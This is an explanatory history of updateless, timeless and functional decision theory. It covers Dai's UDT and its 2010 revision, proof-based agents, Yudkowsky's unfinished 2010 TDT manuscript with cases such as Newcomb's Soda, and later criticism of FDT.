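Dai published his answer to the first problem, later called updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009. He described the agent as a program, S, that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y.

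If S returns Y on the input X, any other program that runs S on X will also receive Y. The choice of output also affects programs that never run S but contain a different routine that logically must give the same answer. Dai treated the physical universe as a program that runs S, so an agent that cares about the universe cares how that program runs.

The agent may not know which program its universe is, so S carries a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on. It also has a utility function U, which scores every combination of histories ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ that these programs might produce. In the simplest case, this amounts to giving each program a weight and each of its histories a value. For each possible output Y, S estimates the probability P_Y of every combination of histories if it returned Y. It then returns the output with the highest total of

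P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)

A component that Dai called the "mathematical intuition" supplies the probabilities. It has to deal with logical uncertainty, and Dai left its workings open.

S never removes a program from the list because of what it observes. S uses the input only to identify which question it is answering. It can ignore programs that don't depend on the answer, because they add the same amount to every option, but it still counts any program that does, even when the input shows that the agent is somewhere else.

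Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, written as a short Python program. He swapped Nesov's coin results, so Omega asks for the money on heads and pays on tails. The AI starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, it ends up with these amounts:

| Output of S on the input "heads" | After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

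An AI that sees heads therefore pays. The policy of paying earns $4,950 more on average than the policy of refusing, which is the figure Nesov gave. Dai noted that the AI must judge how accurate the predictor is. If the predictor is equally reliable for agents that would pay and agents that would refuse, paying is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

The calculation depends on the AI caring about both results of the toss. If its list contained only the program in which the coin lands heads, it would keep the money. UDT therefore does not refute the commenter who wanted to decide from his actual state of information. It precisely describes an agent that settles what it cares about before it observes anything and does not change this afterwards.

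Dai's second example shows why an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the AI states the probability that the next ball will be red. More accurate probabilities earn a higher score. After the first draw, the AI's answer to the input "red" affects only the runs that began with a red ball. In those runs, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the best answer is 4/9, the same answer ordinary updating would give.

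In his third and much more ambitious example, Dai suggested that an agent should by default have preferences over all mathematical structures, since it cannot rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that they all physically exist. He acknowledged that this would require a general treatment of logical uncertainty and a way to translate vague human preferences into preferences about mathematical objects.

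### How the two theories differ

Six days later, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Dai "may have solved" one of TDT's open problems with their updateless theory. He afterwards told Dai without the qualification that he had solved one. The main differences between the theories are these:

| | TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent varies | The result of its decision computation, as a node in a causal graph | The output of its program on a given input |
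| What it does with observations | Updates on them, then recalculates whatever depends on its decision | Uses them to identify the input, and keeps every possible world in the sum |
| How it links choices to outcomes | Surgery on the graph | Logical inference from the supposed output |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Pays |

Dai called Yudkowsky's version "causal" and his own "evidential". Dai's agent provisionally assumes, as an extra axiom, that its program is equivalent to a certain strategy, and then works out what else would be true. He thought this was simpler and asked what the causal graph added. One answer was that a graph lets the agent screen off causes that its decision merely reflects, such as the gene in the chewing-gum case. Yudkowsky suspected, but wasn't sure, that the distinction would disappear if TDT also stopped updating.

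Dai's theory was simple partly because it left the hard step to the mathematical intuition. Drescher's agent reasons that if it chose action 6, action 6 would have to be worth at least 7. Dai replied that S is not programmed to think that way. To evaluate action 6, S would replace itself in the world program with an instruction to return 6 and see what followed. He conceded that this assumed the mathematical intuition worked by substitution. Substitution also does not show what happens to a predictor that runs different code from S. Dai had no general method for making the inference in such cases, just as Yudkowsky had none for drawing the graph.

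### The revision of February 2010

Dai found a fault in his own theory and corrected it on 19 February 2010 in a post called "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)". The original version chose the best output for the input it had received. Dai had assumed that choosing each output this way would produce the best overall strategy. *UDT1.01*, a retrospective from 2024, quotes him as saying he had found an apparent counterexample.

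In his example, two identical agents with the same preferences cannot communicate. They receive different inputs, say 1 and 2, and do well only if they give different outputs, say A and B. The agent with input 1 considers A and asks what the other agent would then do. The other agent is running the same program on a mirror image of the same problem, so any reasoning that leads the first agent to A seems likely to lead the second to A as well. The same is true of B, so the agent has no basis for expecting the outputs to differ.

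The revised theory, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a complete table of inputs and outputs before it looks at its input. There are four tables in this case, and two of them give different outputs for 1 and 2. Both agents do the same calculation and break the tie by the same rule, so they settle on the same table. Each then looks up its own number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gave a formal definition. For each mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

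EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a combination of world histories and M(f, E) is the probability the mathematical intuition gives it if the agent implements f. The agent finds the mapping with the highest total and applies it to whatever input arrives.

Some readers doubted that the original theory had a bug. Dai had never specified the mathematical intuition, so one could build an agent with an intuition that the other copy would choose differently, and the old rule would then succeed. A critic called this cheating, because the designer would be putting the right strategy into the intuition by hand. Both sides seem right, since an agent can coordinate under the old rule, but the rule provides no method for designing such an agent.

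UDT1.1 requires a huge amount of computation. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at the start and again after each of four observations, each with two possible outcomes. It could face 31 different histories, which gives 2^31, or about two billion, complete tables. With nine observations, the number of tables has more than 300 digits. *UDT1.01* adds that the agent would also need to know from the start how its environment would respond to every table.

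### Agents that simulate their predictor

In April 2010, Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which more computing power leaves an agent worse off. The predictor reasons from a general description of the agent instead of simulating it. It knows that the agent uses UDT and is powerful enough to simulate the predictor in full. The agent runs that simulation and learns the prediction. It then gives that prediction a probability of 1 whichever choice it considers, so taking both boxes appears to be worth $1,000 more. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so it leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent too weak to run the simulation might have gotten $1 million.

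Some readers thought the description assumed its conclusion. If the agent were disposed to take one box even after the simulation, the predictor would have worked that out, and the simulation would have shown a full box. This is a good reason to want that disposition, but it does not explain how an agent using UDT would acquire it. Dai's agent does not update on what it observes, but it still treats whatever it has calculated as settled, and so it does worse in Drescher's case. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits a formal model of the problem to Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor.

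### Versions based on proof

In "What a reduction of 'could' could look like", posted on 12 August 2010, Slepnev had already suggested a replacement for the mathematical intuition. His agent has access to its own source code and that of a world program, which returns the agent's final utility. It searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements such as "if the agent returns A, the world returns U". It then takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility.

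For Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent's code twice, once to fill box B and once to make the choice. The agent can prove, without a causal graph or probabilities, that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one.

The method again uses the "if" of formal logic, which makes any "if" statement true when its first half is false. An agent that proved too early that it would not take one box could therefore also prove that taking one box would yield nothing, and might then take both boxes because of that proof. To avoid this, the agent must not know its own decision while it is still searching for proofs.

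Nesov discussed a related puzzle in "Controlling Constant Programs" on 5 September 2010. A world program with no inputs has only one possible result, so it is unclear what an agent inside it could control. Nesov answered that the agent can look for an equivalent description of the program in which the result depends on the agent's action. Suppose the world program returns 1 if the agent outputs an odd number and 0 otherwise. The result is fixed, but an agent that has not yet worked out the result can prove how it depends on the agent's output, and can then choose an odd number.

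## What did the 2010 manuscript argue, and what did it leave unfinished?

A long account of TDT itself appeared in 2010, after some readers had complained about the wait. In 2009, a critic had called TDT vaporware and told Yudkowsky that real artists ship their work. Yudkowsky replied that he had explained it well enough for Dai and some others to understand. He thought any philosophically competent person who had read the right books could rebuild it from *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

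The post gave Dai an intuitive understanding of TDT and some research ideas, but not enough detail to look for flaws. He said that if TDT had a flaw, anyone trying to rebuild it would get stuck without knowing whether the mistake was Yudkowsky's or their own. Yudkowsky answered that he had already written the part he could formalise as an equation, and that Pearl had covered causal graphs. He refused to put the rest in Greek letters because that would make the theory look more finished than it was.

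The Singularity Institute released *Timeless Decision Theory* in 2010. The manuscript's citation gives only the year, but it was out by September, when a reader complained about its length. It is more than 110 pages long, and Yudkowsky spends about half of them trying to persuade professional decision theorists that they need a new theory.

### Newcomb's Soda

In 1969, Nozick asked one-boxers why they rejected the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem but accepted it in cases like the chewing gum problem. Many two-boxers thought the two cases had the same structure. Yudkowsky replies that the cases differ in what people would want to commit to beforehand. A follower of CDT would commit to taking one box before the Predictor's visit, but has no reason to commit to giving up gum, because no commitment can change their genes.

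He then constructs a case, Newcomb's Soda, with the stakes of Newcomb's problem and the structure of the chewing-gum case. Researchers give each participant in a trial one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other an unconscious desire for vanilla. Each participant then picks one ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of people who picked chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of people who picked vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. EDT values the options like this:

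- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

So a follower of EDT eats chocolate, although eating vanilla would earn them $1,000 more whichever soda they drank. The tickle defence does not help here, because nobody can notice the desire.

The same person would choose vanilla if they could commit to a flavour before drinking. A choice made then is no evidence about which soda they will drink, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. Yudkowsky calls this dynamic inconsistency. The person would pay to bind their later self to vanilla, although people who eat vanilla get the same payoff whenever they decide on it. He makes a similar criticism of CDT agents, who would commit in advance to taking one box but would take both if they had not committed.

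A follower of CDT can answer that the early decision causes the million and the late one doesn't. But a follower of EDT could equally say that the early and late decisions provide different evidence. Yudkowsky would reject both excuses, because he thinks only outcomes should count. He admits he has not justified this standard at that point in the manuscript, and a committed two-boxer would not accept it.

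The soda case also depends on the 90% figure applying to the person choosing. Someone who works out that vanilla is better will eat it after either soda, so their choice isn't evidence of which soda they drank. Yudkowsky raises this problem for the gum story, where chewing stops being evidence of the gene once everyone has read the research and reasoned the same way. For the soda, he says only that people are good enough at rationalising their desires to make the figure believable.

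Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box, and two of them chose vanilla at once. The third said chocolate, reconsidered, and switched to vanilla. Yudkowsky used these answers against a suggestion Nozick made in 1993, that people weigh the recommendations of EDT and CDT. In both problems, EDT favours one option by $799,000 and CDT favours the other by $1,000. Anyone who gave the two theories the same weights in both problems would therefore have to choose either one box and chocolate or two boxes and vanilla.

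The three one-boxers did neither, but the answers of three friends of the theory's inventor are very weak evidence, and one of the three changed their answer. Yudkowsky acknowledges the small sample. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he also mentions informal experiments in an online chat, where most people's choices fitted TDT better than EDT or CDT, but he gives no numbers. Such results could only show how people choose, and a two-boxer thinks many people choose badly.

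### Which problems are a fair test of a decision rule?

Yudkowsky generalises from commitments to whole decision rules. A rule is reflectively inconsistent if its user wishes they had a different one, as followers of CDT do when they expect to meet Newcomb's problem. The one exception he allows is an agent that values its way of thinking so highly that no prize could persuade it to switch, but he regards this kind of consistency as trivial.

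Wanting to switch away from a rule does not always discredit it, though. Suppose a superintelligence offers a parent box A, which holds $1,000, or box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent chooses by alphabetical order. It can read the parent's thoughts, so taking box A in order to save her doesn't count. An AI that could rewrite itself would install an alphabetical rule for the occasion. Yudkowsky does not conclude that alphabetical order is a better way to make decisions, because the superintelligence rewards how the parent reasons and ignores which box they take.

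To exclude such cases, he sorts problems by what determines the outcome:

| Type of problem | What the outcome may depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-determined | Only what the agent has actually done | Pressing one of two buttons that pay different sums |
| Decision-determined | What the agent does or will do when it faces the choice, including accurate predictions of this | Newcomb's problem |
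| Neither | Other facts about the agent, such as its genes or its reasoning | The alphabetical boxes |

Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Both kinds can involve chance, so a predictor that is right 90% of the time is acceptable. Nozick's original problem is not quite decision-determined, because his predictor left box B empty for anyone it expected to decide by tossing a coin.

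Yudkowsky calls a problem decision-determined if the outcome depends only on the choice. He applies this test to the process that produces the outcomes, because a record of past outcomes can be misleading. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B causes a month's illness in people with one gene and a day's illness in people with another. If only people with the first gene have ever tried B, everyone who chose it was ill for a month, so the outcome appears to depend only on the choice when it also depends on the gene.

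He then introduces Gloria, an imaginary agent who knows how each possible decision leads to outcomes in a decision-determined problem and makes the decision with the highest expected value. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box. She could be a short computer program that reads a table and has no belief that her act changes what is in the box. On action-determined problems, a follower of CDT does as well as she does. On other decision-determined problems, a follower of CDT can match her only by committing early enough, whereas she needs no warning.

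No agent can reliably beat Gloria on these problems, but this follows almost directly from how Yudkowsky defined her. It does not show that her choices are rational, and he is careful not to claim that it does. A two-boxer can accept everything he says about Gloria and reply that she was lucky in what the Predictor expected of her. Yudkowsky thinks he has shown that someone who uses CDT and cares only about results would want to become more like her if they expected to face such problems.

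It then matters whether anyone ever faces such problems. Yudkowsky's main example is Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver is selfish and would spend $20 on food and petrol to earn $100, so he is not rewarding irrationality, and real drivers have some ability to guess whom to trust. Yudkowsky argues that even if other people's treatment of us depends on our dispositions to a degree of only 0.0001, CDT will calculate slightly wrong values. Reputation can often give a follower of CDT a reason to be trustworthy, but this reason may fail. In a series of exactly five Newcomb problems, the follower of CDT will take both boxes in the last round, and the Predictor knows it. Taking one box in the fourth round therefore gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

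The definition also fits the hitchhiker problem awkwardly. Yudkowsky says that the outcome may depend only on decisions the agent definitely faces at some point, but a traveller whom the driver leaves in the desert never has to decide whether to pay. Taken strictly, the definition excludes this case even with a perfect driver, yet Yudkowsky treats it as one that Gloria can handle. The same clause would exclude counterfactual mugging, because a person never faces the choice if the coin lands heads. Without the clause, Gloria would pay Omega and TDT would not.

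### Paying to stay ignorant

The manuscript also makes an argument about the value of information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the Predictor will wait and fill box B according to what the agent actually does, and that otherwise it will act on a prediction as usual. A CDT agent who doesn't know which will happen takes one box, because a 10% chance of causing a million-dollar payment is worth far more than $1,000. If the Predictor is reliable, this agent always gets the million.

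Before the Predictor acts, a friend offers to tell the agent which kind of round it will be. A follower of CDT who accepts will take both boxes in 90% of cases and get $1,000, so their average falls to about $100,900. They would therefore pay up to about $899,100 to stay ignorant. Yudkowsky considers this a terrible sign for a decision theory. A defender could reply that the Predictor reacts to what the agent will know, so hearing the news is itself harmful. This explains why refusing makes sense by CDT's standards, but Gloria would have no reason to refuse.

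Yudkowsky also describes a side bet. The Predictor has filled box B for 63 of the last 100 people. A third button takes both boxes and bets $100 that box B is full, returning $500 if it is. Someone who puts the chance at 63% expects to gain $215 from the bet and presses the button. They lose the $100, because the Predictor foresaw that they would take both boxes and left box B empty. He acknowledges that a follower of CDT can avoid this loss by predicting their own choice first. But they would have to change their forecast if they then decided to try taking one box, whereas a follower of TDT could try either option and see the result they had predicted for it.

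EDT, CDT and TDT can all correctly forecast the result of the choice their user makes. They differ on what would have followed from other choices, which nobody can observe, so Yudkowsky does not claim that experiments could settle the dispute. He proposes picking the method of imagining those other choices that leads to good outcomes, thus returning to the standard he defended in 2008.

### Is TDT reflectively consistent?

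*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* claims that TDT is reflectively consistent whenever an agent's algorithm affects its payoff only through the type of decision it makes. Dai offered his Prisoner's Dilemma with three programs as a counterexample, since even a TDT agent would do better to submit a CDT program. Dai argued that if TDT agents had to play in person and could rewrite themselves, they would abandon TDT before the game began. Another commenter imagined a child born with a mutation for CDT among people who all use TDT. The child defects while his neighbours cooperate, and he has a happier life than they do.

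Yudkowsky's reply that the case falls outside his class of problems seems correct. Omega's AIs read the submitted program, so they can respond differently to two programs that both defect, depending on why each one defects. But the reply makes the claim much narrower, because it no longer covers games between programs that can read each other's code, which a decision theory for AI ought to handle.

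He also objected that a follower of TDT with a good reason to become a CDT agent would already have a good reason to defect, and would not need to rewrite anything. Dai answered that rewriting would make the player look exactly like someone who had always used CDT, so the other AIs could not punish the switch. Yudkowsky compared such a player to a piece of cardboard marked "D" for defect. A large group of TDT agents might sensibly keep cooperating even if a few of their opponents were players of this kind. Those players would score higher, but he did not think this made them more rational.

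This argument sounds like a two-boxer explaining away the wealth of one-boxers, and Yudkowsky saw that the resemblance was a danger. A piece of cardboard that says "only take box B" does better in Newcomb's problem than an agent that follows CDT. He answered by asking who writes on the cardboard. Anyone who chooses "D" because they expect TDT agents to cooperate is reasoning about how those agents will respond, and so is not really a piece of cardboard. Dai was not persuaded, and asked whether it was better to be reflectively consistent or to win.

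Yudkowsky (2016) returned to the problem in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, which discusses a version where no agent sees another's code. One CDT agent plays against 99 agents using logical decision theories (LDT), his later name for TDT and its relatives. The 99 cooperate to avoid defecting against each other, and the CDT agent defects against them all.

In response, he imagines a $20 bill lying in the street. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up the bill. A follower of CDT would call this a fair problem, because picking up money cannot cause a past bombing. But the LDT agent has a reason to leave the bill that the CDT agent lacks. The analogy shows that doing better on a problem that is fair by CDT's standard need not reflect better reasoning. The tournament is less clearly unfair in this way, since nobody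 in it has singled out an algorithm for punishment.

### What the manuscript lacks

Yudkowsky states the central procedure only in words. He postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add significant steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who takes into account that they have decided on it. Yudkowsky says he needs to work through an example to show why the extra steps are necessary. The next section, on free will, is the last, and the manuscript ends without giving the algorithm or the extra steps.

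This gap weakens the argument about Gloria. Yudkowsky says that TDT makes the same choices as she does on decision-determined problems whose workings the agent fully understands, but he cannot prove it without a complete algorithm. Gloria also has the correct table of decisions and outcomes by definition, while a TDT agent has to work it out from a causal graph. Yudkowsky leaves open how to assign probabilities to the results of computations, suggesting for now that one "ask a human mathematician". He also calls his treatment of imperfect predictors somewhat ad hoc.

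He also promises in the abstract to review the Prisoner's Dilemma and show that TDT formalises Hofstadter's superrationality, but the table of contents lists no section on the dilemma. Readers can work out the simplest case, where the players are two copies of one program, in the same way as Newcomb's problem, but not the harder case where the players are only roughly alike.

The other promised result is that followers of EDT or CDT who can modify themselves will choose to imitate TDT on a large class of problems. Yudkowsky argues for this informally, using the example of Reena, a follower of CDT who can make binding resolutions. Reena does not know which problems she will face, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do, and in his words "transforms herself wholly into Gloria". This is an overstatement because, as he had pointed out to Drescher in 2009, a follower of CDT has no reason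 to change how they respond to predictors that have already examined them. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* more accurately says that CDT turns itself into a "crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

The reader who complained in September 2010 had given up after about 25 pages and skipped ahead to look for the theory. They had hoped for an equation but found one long, confusing sentence. At the end they found a notice that the manuscript "was cut off here", followed by a single reference. A cleaned-up copy has a fuller bibliography but omits the notice, so anyone who reads only that copy could easily miss that the text is unfinished.

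### Later versions and criticism

Other people later tried to supply what was missing. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2023) presents TDT as a decision algorithm alongside EDT and CDT, using Bayesian networks, the probabilistic diagrams on which Pearl's causal graphs are based. Yudkowsky moved on to a successor, functional decision theory (FDT), which he and Nate Soares described in a 2017 paper. An agent using FDT treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares still had no general account of what would follow if a function had a different output.

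In his 2018 criticism of FDT, Schwarz describes a man who knows that having a child would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT tells him to have a child. Schwarz considers this plainly bad advice, since the man already exists and nothing he does now can change that. He adds that followers of FDT have worse lives in this situation than followers of CDT.

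A defender of FDT could call the case unfair by the standard of the 2010 manuscript, because the man's existence depends on which rule his father followed as well as on his own choice. But FDT recommends having the child because it treats the father's decision and the son's as one output. If that is right, it is hard to dismiss the case as one that penalizes the man for his algorithm regardless of his choice.
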